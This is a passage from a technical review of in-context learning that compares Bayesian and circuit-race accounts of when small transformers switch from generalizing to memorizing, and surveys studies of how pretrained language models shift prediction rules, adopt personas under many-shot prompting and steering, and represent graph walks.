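Something similar may happen between the two bigram rules for Markov chains, although the layers' roles are reversed. Bigram inference and bigram retrieval both use the first layer to copy the previous state, but they differ in the second layer. A network with an induction head already has the first half of the retrieval circuit, so bigram inference could help the network learn the retrieval rule that later replaces it. It could also delay that change by removing much of the loss that would drive it. Gibson and colleagues' networks with a uniform second layer can't form an induction head. Comparing how soon bigram retrieval appears in those networks and in ordinary ones of the same width would help to show which effect is larger.

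## A Bayesian account: lower loss against greater complexity

The circuit-race account explains which rule a network uses by how quickly each circuit forms. Wurgaft and colleagues explain much the same behaviour without looking inside the network. They model it as a Bayesian learner that prefers simple rules and learns inefficiently from its data. The resulting formula has three free parameters and predicts the network's output through most of training.

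The formula combines two predictors. The memorizing one knows the training tasks, while the generalizing one knows only the distribution they came from. For Markov chains, these would be bigram retrieval and bigram inference. The formula treats the network's prediction as a weighted average,

$$P(j) = w\,P_{\text{mem}}(j) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{gen}}(j), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ is the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor. If $\eta = 0$ the two have equal weight, and if $\eta = 3$ the memorizing predictor has 95% of it.

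The account applies Bayesian inference at two levels. Within a sequence, each predictor infers which task probably generated that sequence. Over training, the learner infers which predictor to rely on.

### Deriving the log-odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the memorizing predictor are its prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities that the two predictors give to the training data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and two assumptions then give

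$$\eta(u,K) = \gamma\,u^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta\ell(K) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big[C_{\text{mem}}(K)^{\beta} - C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big].$$

Here $u$ is the number of training steps and $K$ the number of tasks. The loss gap $\Delta\ell(K)$ is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. Each $C$ is a predictor's complexity in bits, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the fitted numbers. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the attention parameter of the same name.)

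The loss term measures the evidence from training. A predictor with average loss $\ell$ gives $n$ training examples a total probability of $e^{-n\ell}$, so an ideal learner's log-odds rise by $n\,\Delta\ell$ after $n$ examples. A neural network gets less out of each example. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that its loss approaches a final value as a power law, $\ell(u) = \ell(\infty) + A/u^{\alpha}$. They add up the excess loss over training and divide by a predictor's average loss to get an effective number of examples:

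$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{s=1}^{u}\frac{A}{s^{\alpha}} \approx \gamma\,u^{1-\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$, training four times as long provides only twice the evidence. The constant $\gamma$ absorbs $A$ and therefore depends on batch size and sequence length.

This step works only if both predictors share one value of $\gamma$, as they do in the final formula. If each predictor's effective number of examples used that predictor's own loss, the losses would cancel and the evidence term would vanish. It is therefore safer to treat the formula as a reasonable guess and judge it by the fits.

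The complexity term comes from the assumption that networks favour simple solutions. Before training, a predictor has a probability proportional to $2^{-C^{\beta}}$, where $C$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. A program for the memorizing predictor has to contain all $K$ tasks, so it gets longer as $K$ grows, while the generalizing program's length stays the same. The exponent $\beta$ sets how strongly extra length lowers a predictor's probability.

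Early in training, the network has seen little evidence, so the simpler, generalizing predictor dominates. The evidence grows while the penalty for complexity stays fixed, so the memorizing predictor eventually replaces it. With few tasks the penalty is small, and the network may memorize almost at once.

### Measuring complexity by compressing files

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the size of a compressed program gives an upper bound. Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor in Python, removed the comments and added any tables it needed, such as the contents of every training urn. They compressed the result with four standard programs and used the size of the smallest file as their estimate. They left out the software library that both predictors use.

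This measure reflects how short a program is in Python, which may differ from how easy it is for a transformer to compute. The difference mattered in three of the classification experiments. With few items, the memorizing and generalizing programs were about the same size, yet the networks strongly tended to memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in those experiments, which improved the fit but was not part of the theory.

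### How well the formula fits

The tests cover urns, linear regression and classification. Wurgaft and colleagues varied the sequence length, the size of the task and the width of the feedforward layer, which produced 72 maps of training steps against number of tasks. Each map combines 11 training runs. The researchers fitted the three parameters to the networks' predictions at 80% of the points on each map and kept the other 20% for testing.

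They also measured where each network lies between the two predictors, without using the formula. If $d$ is a distance between predictions, the network's position is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(\text{network},\text{gen}) - d(\text{network},\text{mem})}{d(\text{gen},\text{mem})}\right),$$

which is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. The fitted weight $w$ should be close to this number.

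| Task | Match with the network's predictions, mean over maps | Correlation of $w$ with the network's position |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\beta$ the complexity penalty was far too strong, and without $\alpha$ memorization came too quickly. Widening the feedforward layer lowered the fitted $\beta$, so wider networks have a weaker complexity penalty and memorize more tasks.

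These results are impressive for a formula with three parameters per map, whereas Park and colleagues' method fits separate weights at every point. But the formula applies only after an early stage in which neither predictor describes the network, and the fits use only tasks seen in training.

Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit the formula to Markov chains, where a network can also use either unigram or bigram statistics. They expect that adding this distinction would be straightforward, but it may not be. The two inference rules differ by a few lines of code, and after 400 states the bigram rule's error is 0.26 nats lower. A formula that weighs loss against file size would probably favour bigram inference almost from the start, and so would not explain the long plateau at unigram inference.

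### When memorization takes over

The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta = 0$. Solving for the number of steps gives

$$u^{*}(K) = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(C_{\text{mem}}(K)^{\beta} - C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta\ell(K)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For urns with eight types of ball and sequences of 128 draws, the loss gap between the generalizing and memorizing predictors follows from their definitions. Over a whole sequence, the generalizing predictor's loss is about 9.2 nats higher than that of a predictor given the urn's contents. The memorizing predictor's loss is higher by about $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of urns, because it has to infer which urn the draws come from. With 64 urns, the gap is $(9.2 - 4.2)/128$, or 0.039 nats per draw.

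The other numbers are illustrative, not fitted. Suppose each predictor's code compresses to 4,000 bits, each stored urn adds 200 bits, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, and $\gamma = 10$. With 64 urns, the memorizing program takes 16,800 bits, so the complexity penalty is $\ln 2 \times (\sqrt{16{,}800} - \sqrt{4{,}000}) \approx 46$. Memorization takes over after $(46/0.39)^2$, or about 14,000, steps.

| Number of urns | Loss gap (nats per draw) | Complexity penalty | Takeover (steps) |
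|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.039 | 46 | 14,000 |
| 128 | 0.034 | 75 | 49,000 |
| 256 | 0.029 | 119 | 170,000 |

Each doubling of the number of urns multiplies the takeover time by about 3.5. With more urns, the program is longer, and storing it lowers the loss by less because it takes longer to work out which urn is in use. The exponent, 2 here, magnifies both effects. With a small enough $\beta$, the takeover time would instead grow more slowly than $K$ until the loss gap became very small.

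To test the prediction, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million, lowering the learning rate during training. The takeover time did grow faster than the number of urns, but the last two measured takeovers came later than the formula predicted. At a constant learning rate, some networks stopped moving towards the memorizing predictor before they reached it.

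### Longer training sequences

Memorizing helps most before the context has revealed the task. After $t$ draws from an urn with $m$ types of ball, the generalizing predictor's error is about $(m-1)/2t$, so late in a long sequence there is little left to gain. Longer training sequences contain more of these late positions, which lowers the average gap. With 64 urns:

| Training sequence length, $L$ | Loss gap per draw (nats) | Loss gap per sequence (nats) |
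|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.039 | 5.0 |
| 256 | 0.029 | 7.3 |
| 320 | 0.025 | 8.1 |

The same dilution affects Markov chains, but it starts later because each row of the transition matrix must be estimated from its own data. For 64 chains, the average gap between the ideal bigram rules falls from about 0.23 nats per prediction in sequences 100 states long to 0.15 in sequences 400 states long.

If nothing else changed, going from 128 to 256 draws in the example would nearly double the takeover time. But a longer sequence also contains more total evidence, which can increase $\gamma$. If doubling the length doubled $\gamma$, memorization would take over in about half as many steps. The formula therefore can't predict whether longer sequences increase or decrease the takeover time without a further assumption about $\gamma$.

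Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on urn sequences of 128, 256 and 320 draws. They write that the formula captures the effect of length, but they show which way the boundary moves only in the maps.

More direct evidence comes from Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, who study the same urn task with no fitted parameters. They calculate how well an ideal learner could do after $n$ training sequences if it had to estimate the contents of the urns. Each of the $K$ urns supplies about $nL/K$ draws, so compared with the full memorizing predictor the learner loses about

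$$\frac{K(m-1)}{2nL}$$

nats per draw. Only the total number of draws, $nL$, matters, so sequences twice as long allow memorization after half as many of them. One-layer transformers followed this rule. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the loss on seen urns against the number of draws per stored probability, the results for different lengths and numbers of urns fell on one curve.

A longer sequence reduces the benefit of memorizing at each prediction but supplies more data for memorizing. Which effect matters more depends on whether data or training time is the limiting factor. Cagnetta and Christensen varied the amount of data and tuned the length of training, so their result covers the case where data are scarce.

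The networks of Wurgaft and colleagues have plenty of data. Each training step has 64 sequences of 128 draws, or 8,192 draws, while 512 urns have only 4,096 probabilities. After 100 steps, an ideal learner would be within about 0.002 nats of the memorizing predictor, compared with a loss gap of about 0.024. The real networks needed far more training. Their long generalizing stage must come from how they learn, which the account describes with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ but does not explain.

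Longer sequences can favour memorizing in the race between circuits by delaying the induction head. The two main Markov chain studies give weak evidence for the opposite effect, since the threshold was about 64 chains with sequences of 512 states and about 94 with sequences of 256. But the studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that task diversity improves generalization most when contexts are long. This could simply be because longer contexts give the generalizing predictor more data.

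### Fixed weights within a sequence

The weight $w$ depends on the number of training steps and tasks but not on the test sequence. Even with this fixed weight, the formula can produce early ascent on a new task, because both predictors' outputs change as the context grows. But it can't describe a network that shifts weight toward one predictor based on what the context contains.

An ideal predictor that allowed for new tasks would also update the weight as it read. In the example with 64 urns, reading 128 draws from a seen urn would add about 5 nats to the log-odds of the memorizing predictor, raising its weight from 50% to more than 99%.

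The good fits don't rule this out, because they use only seen tasks, where the two predictors agree closely once the context is long. Wurgaft and colleagues leave unseen tasks for later work. They also ask whether the same trade-off could explain sudden changes of behaviour within a prompt, but have not modelled these changes.

### A similar trade-off in linear regression

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar formula from a different theory. They trained two-layer networks with 2.65 million weights on one to 32,768 regression tasks. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that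 of ridge regression during training and then rose.

To follow the change, they recorded all the networks' predictions on a shared set of sequences and reduced them to two dimensions. Networks trained on few tasks moved straight towards the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, the paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning back. The sequences came from a task that every network had been trained on, so the detour is visible without testing on new tasks.

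Their explanation uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. After $n$ examples, the log-odds in favour of the memorizing solution are approximately

$$n\,\Delta\ell - \Delta\lambda\,\ln n,$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the memorizing solution's local learning coefficient minus the generalizing solution's. This coefficient acts as an effective number of parameters. In an ordinary statistical model it is half the number of parameters, and it is smaller if the weights can change in many directions without affecting the loss. The complexity cost grows with the data here, but so slowly that the loss term always wins in the end.

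Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient by randomly perturbing the weights of trained networks and measuring how much the loss rose. For networks that memorized, the coefficient grew with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience began, as the theory requires. The coefficient stopped growing above 32 tasks, which the theory does not predict. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on more than 32 tasks had memorized them incompletely.

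Unlike file size, this measure reflects what is complex for the network. But it requires a trained network, so it can't be calculated for an ideal predictor in advance. The theory therefore explains the order of events but doesn't predict when the takeover happens.

### Where the Bayesian and kinetic accounts disagree

Both the Bayesian account and the race between circuits predict that more tasks favour generalization, and that generalization is temporary at an intermediate number of tasks, so the maps alone are not enough to choose between them. Results from different random seeds, interventions on training and very long runs are more informative.

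The Bayesian formula gives the same weight $w$ to every network with the same $K$ and the same amount of training, and near a boundary it predicts a mixture. Near the lower threshold, however, Gibson and colleagues found that some random seeds led to an induction head and others did not. The formula could match the average $w$ across seeds without describing the networks in either group.

An even clearer test comes from Gibson and colleagues, who roughly doubled the threshold by slowing the induction head. Slowing it does not change the loss gap, the file sizes or the local learning coefficients. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would therefore not have predicted the shift, although they could fit new values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ afterwards.

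These results concern only the lower threshold. They don't show that a race between an induction head and a retrieval circuit causes every case of transience. The one-layer networks in the urn task have no induction head, yet they also generalize first and memorize later. The loss gap explains why a network would eventually leave a generalizing solution that already works, but a race to form the first circuit doesn't.

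In Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task, memorizing barely lowers the loss of a network that copies well. Copying still faded in their transformer, but only when they penalized large weights more heavily in the attention layer than in the feedforward layers. Lower loss is therefore not the only possible reason for transience.

The accounts also differ on whether memorization always returns. For any finite number of tasks, the memorizing predictor has a slightly lower loss, so both Bayesian formulas predict that the network eventually uses it. Cagnetta and Christensen likewise call transience inevitable as the training data grow, unless something limits the network or its training. Gibson and colleagues estimate that their network reaches such a limit at around 7,000 chains.

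The predicted delays also grow differently. In the fit by Gibson and colleagues, leaving out its small correction, going from 100 to 1,000 chains lengthens the delay by only about a third, and the delay rises steeply only near the limit. Wurgaft and colleagues find that the delay already grows faster than $K$ at a few hundred urns. However, Gibson and colleagues measure the delay to the first sign of memorizing, while Wurgaft and colleagues measure it to the halfway point between the predictors.

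Raventós and colleagues had concluded that, above the threshold, regression networks only get closer to ridge regression as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, over 100,000 steps, networks trained on 256 or 512 regression tasks were approaching both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, and approaching the memorizing predictor faster. This contradicts the earlier conclusion, but it doesn't show that the networks will end up closer to the memorizing predictor.

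Carroll and colleagues leave open why their networks trained on many tasks never moved away from ridge regression. They list three possible reasons, which are limited capacity, too little training and a gradual loss of the ability to learn. The speed at which the learning rate rose also mattered in one regression experiment, where a network moved towards memorizing as predicted when the rate reached its full value over 500 steps, but not over 5,000. An ideal Bayesian learner has no learning rate, so the formula would need a theory of training to account for this.

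## Context-driven shifts in pretrained language models

Ordinary text doesn't give a language model a fixed list of Markov chains to memorise. It contains many recurring patterns, but nobody can list them all or calculate what ideal retrieval would predict from them. Researchers can still compare a large model's predictions with those of the two inference rules, because these rules use only the context.

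### Markov sequences in a prompt

Park and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-3.1, a family of language models from Meta, using the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They sampled one ten-state transition matrix, wrote the states as the digits 0 to 9 separated by commas, and collected each model's predictions on 300 sequences. They restricted the output to the ten digits.

When the prompt didn't mention Markov chains, the models' errors fell between those of unigram and bigram inference, and larger models had smaller errors. A second prompt described the sequence as Markovian, and a third added that each state depends only on the one before it. These descriptions clearly improved the 70B model's predictions.

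A model's error can fall between those of two prediction rules even if the model doesn't mix them. Bigram inference with too large a pseudo-count would produce such an error, as would an induction head that gives some attention to positions that don't match. Testing longer contexts would distinguish these two explanations, because only the pseudo-count's effect fades as the context grows. Park and colleagues suggest decomposing the language models' outputs into prediction rules, as they did for their small networks, but leave this to future work.

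*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests language models from the Qwen and Llama families on 234 hidden Markov models, with contexts ranging from 4 to 2,048 observations. In a hidden Markov model, the states follow a Markov chain but the observer sees only a noisy signal from each one, so older observations can still help predict the next.

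Accuracy generally rose with context and then levelled off. It came close to the accuracy of an algorithm that knows the true probabilities, except when the process was very noisy or its hidden state changed slowly. In an example with eight states and eight possible observations, Qwen2.5-7B predicted better than bigram counting, the best of the rules that count runs of one to four observations, so the model was doing more than counting pairs. Dai and colleagues don't test whether the model changes rules as the context grows.

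### Belief as a function of the number of examples

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula describes how a network's preference between two predictors changes over training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same formula to a trained model, replacing the number of training steps with the number of examples in the prompt.

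In their main experiments, they ask a model whether a given statement is something it would say. The prompt begins with up to 128 other questions, each answered as a particular persona would answer it. The five personas include a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

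They also steer the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations at one layer. To find the vector, they subtract the average activations for answers that don't match the persona from the average for answers that do. If $n$ is the number of examples and $s$ the steering strength, the formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{default})} = b + a\,s + \gamma\,n^{1-\alpha}.$$

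The constant $b$ is the log-odds before any examples, and $a$ measures how well the steering vector works. Every example fits the persona and contradicts the default behaviour but, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, each further example adds less evidence than the one before. (One intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make the persona less likely as examples accumulate.)

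The two behaviours are equally likely at

$$n^* = \left[-\frac{a\,s+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With the illustrative values $b=-6$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probability of the persona's answer without steering rises quickly but smoothly, from about 5% after 4 examples to 50% after 16 and 95% after 36. Steering with strength 1 moves the crossover from 16 examples to about 7, and strength −1 moves it to about 28.

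Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, using 25 numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths.

| Model | Correlation with the model's probabilities | Correlation for the crossover $n^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It was 0.96 for a task that required learning scrambled sentiment labels for financial news, and 0.87 for personas that models already resemble.

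These figures come from held-out data, but Bigelow and colleagues held out groups of neighbouring steering strengths and included the full range of example counts in every fit. The results therefore show that the formula can predict behaviour at a steering strength left out of the fit, but they don't test whether it can predict a switch at 64 examples from behaviour at 16 or fewer. The fits also use averages over 100 prompts, which could form a smooth curve even if the model switched suddenly on each prompt but at different points.

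The S shape is weak evidence for Bayesian inference. With two possible answers, a model's probability is always an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores, so any circuit that steadily raises one score will produce such a curve. The finding that examples and steering add up in the log-odds is more informative, since the model could have combined them in other ways. This additivity fails under very strong steering, where the model's answers approach 50% however many examples it has read.

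*BayesBench* (2026), which tests how seven open-weight models update their beliefs over many turns, found that larger models can overreact to coin tosses instead of underweighting them. Their predictions move towards the extremes while the Bayesian answer stays moderate.

### Structure or copying

A random walk on a graph is a Markov chain in which every neighbour of the current point is equally likely to come next. In 2025, Park, Lee and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B long walks on a four-by-four grid whose 16 points were unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird". As the context grew, the model assigned more probability to neighbours of the current word. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the words formed a grid.

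Did the model work out the shape of the graph, or did it only copy words that had followed the current one before? Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tested this by mixing walks on the grid with walks on a 16-word ring, in segments of 100 words. They fitted an S-curve like the one above to the accuracy on each graph and let the starting log-odds depend on how complex the graph is:

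$$b_k = b_0 - \lambda\, C_k.$$

The complexity $C_k$ is four bits per edge, or 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted $\lambda$ was positive, so the model needed more context to settle on the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would treat all transitions alike and give a $\lambda$ of about zero.

That prediction is uncertain because copying could also be slower on the grid. A typical grid word has three neighbours and a ring word has two, so a copying circuit has to divide its support among more words on the grid. Suppose the circuit has 12 points to split evenly among the neighbours' scores, and all other words have a combined weight of 200 after exponentiation. The two ring neighbours then get 80% of the probability in total, while the three grid neighbours get only 45%. In one of the two versions of the experiment, the fit also pushed $b_0$ to the edge of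 its allowed range, which makes the estimate of $\lambda$ unreliable there.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that the switch to the grid comes later when the ring takes up more of the context. Copying predicts this too, because if half of the context comes from the ring, the model has to read twice as much to see the same number of grid steps.

The evidence from activations has similar gaps. With an equal mixture, principal component analysis of the averaged activations showed both graphs, in perpendicular directions. The method always produces perpendicular directions, so only the presence of both graphs is informative. A measure of how far apart neighbours lie rose slightly as context grew, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a lower value means a better match with the graph.

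In one causal test, the researchers paired 200 grid walks with 200 ring walks, each 1,400 words long, so that both walks in a pair ended in the same word. They ran the model on the ring walk but replaced its residual stream at the last word with the one from the grid walk. A score of 0 means that the model favoured ring neighbours as much as it did without the replacement, and 1 means that it favoured grid neighbours as much as it did after the grid walk. The score was 0.60 when they replaced the residual stream at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

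The last figure is nearly guaranteed, because at layer 30 of a 32-layer model the residual stream already contains most of the prediction. The replacement also raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring walk. But those pairs would have appeared in the grid walk, which crosses each of the grid's 24 edges about 58 times on average, so an induction head could have put them into the vector before the researchers moved it. A test of structure would need pairs missing from both walks.

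The steering test is harder to explain by copying. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activations for ring walks from those for grid walks and added the resulting vector to the model's activations on new ring walks. At the highest strength, it closed 45% of the gap between the two preferences, while a random vector of the same size closed 2%. Because the same vector was used for every final word, it can't hold a separate list of successors for each. The steering vector resembles the pooled vector of the task recognition head, which identifies the chain, while the current state determines the row. However, steering had much less effect on individual neighbours that hadn't appeared in the ring walk.

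Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying circuits and a representation of the graph both contribute to the same prediction. Experiments that remove parts of the model suggest that copying contributes most. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours |
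|---|---|
| none | about 90% |
| 32 random heads | about 85% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% |
| 32 strongest previous-word heads | about 30% |

Unigram inference would score about 21% on this grid, so the intact model clearly uses pairs of adjacent words. Arditi also shows that a plot of the words' vectors can look like a grid even if the model has no knowledge of the grid. This happens when each word starts with a random vector and receives the average of its neighbours' vectors. Heads that copy the previous word do roughly this averaging, because the previous word in a walk is always a neighbour.

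The picture is partly a by-product, but it also contributes to the model's accuracy. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions in the residual stream that held most of the grid picture, and accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions changed nothing. Switching off the 32 main copying heads lowered accuracy to 28%. Switching off those heads and removing the three grid directions together lowered it to 20%, about the level of unigram inference or a random guess among the 16 words.

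Neither account fully explains the timing. A perfect copying rule would be right whenever the current word had occurred before, which is nearly always true after about the first hundred steps. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 1,000 words to reach 90%, so a lack of evidence about the transitions doesn't explain the delay. An initial bias toward ordinary text, which the context has to overcome, would produce such a delay. Arditi leaves open why the grid picture also appears late, even though the previous-word heads are active from the start.

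A model may also make little use of the structure visible in its activations when it isn't directly continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B, whose activations generally came to match the graph as the context grew. The models predicted valid neighbours when they continued the walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to predict in the reply, a few formatting tokens later, even though their activations matched the graph equally well.

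### What carries over from the Markov experiments

In all these experiments, the context has competing explanations, evidence builds up as the context grows, and behaviour changes fairly quickly when a different explanation becomes the best supported. The same is true of the ideal predictor that weighs stored chains against new ones, but the two cases differ in what the researchers know about the competing explanations.

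| | Small Markov networks | Personas | Graph walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | stored chains or counting | persona or default behaviour | grid or ring |
| Evidence | transitions | answered questions | steps of the walk |
| What the model stored in training | a known list of matrices | unknown | unknown |
| Where the strength of evidence comes from | calculated from the rules | fitted | fitted |

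For a small Markov network, we can calculate how much context the network needs for retrieval. We can't do this for a psychopathic persona because we can't list the model's other personas or say how common each was in training. The fitted constants $b$ and $\gamma$ stand in for this missing information. They describe when a switch happens without accounting for why it happens at that point, and they would fit equally well whether the model retrieves a persona or infers it from the examples.

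### Switching lengths in newer models

No published study appears to have mapped the context lengths at which newer language models switch prediction rules. The closest is *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash on games of rock-paper-scissors. A model reads 100 to 1,000 rounds and picks each player's strategy from a list. Sixteen of the strategies use fixed move frequencies, and three are Markov strategies in which each move depends on the opponent's last move.

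The prompt lists the candidates, so this is a retrieval task with known alternatives. A simple maximum-likelihood rule identified every player at every length. The language models generally got worse with more rounds. GPT-5, one of the better ones, detected 92% of the Markov players after 100 rounds, 70% after 500 and 80% after 1,000. In the small networks, by contrast, a longer context always lowered the error on seen chains. The tasks differ, however, because the language models had to identify a strategy and then name it, while the small networks only had to predict the next state.

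A second experiment is closer to the Markov chain studies. The models continue a random sequence of the letters A, B and C in which each letter depends on the previous one, two, four or eight. Wang and colleagues measure how much better the true conditional probabilities explain the continuation than letter frequencies alone do. With a prefix of 2,048 letters, the models often beat this unigram baseline when each letter depends on up to four previous letters, but the advantage falls sharply at eight.

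Part of that fall comes from a lack of data, since there are 6,561 possible runs of eight letters and the prefix has room for fewer than a third of them. Yet a program that counted long runs where it could, and shorter ones elsewhere, held up better at eight than the language models did. Lengthening the prefix from 256 to 2,048 letters helped some models but not others. Two lengths are too few to locate any switch between rules.
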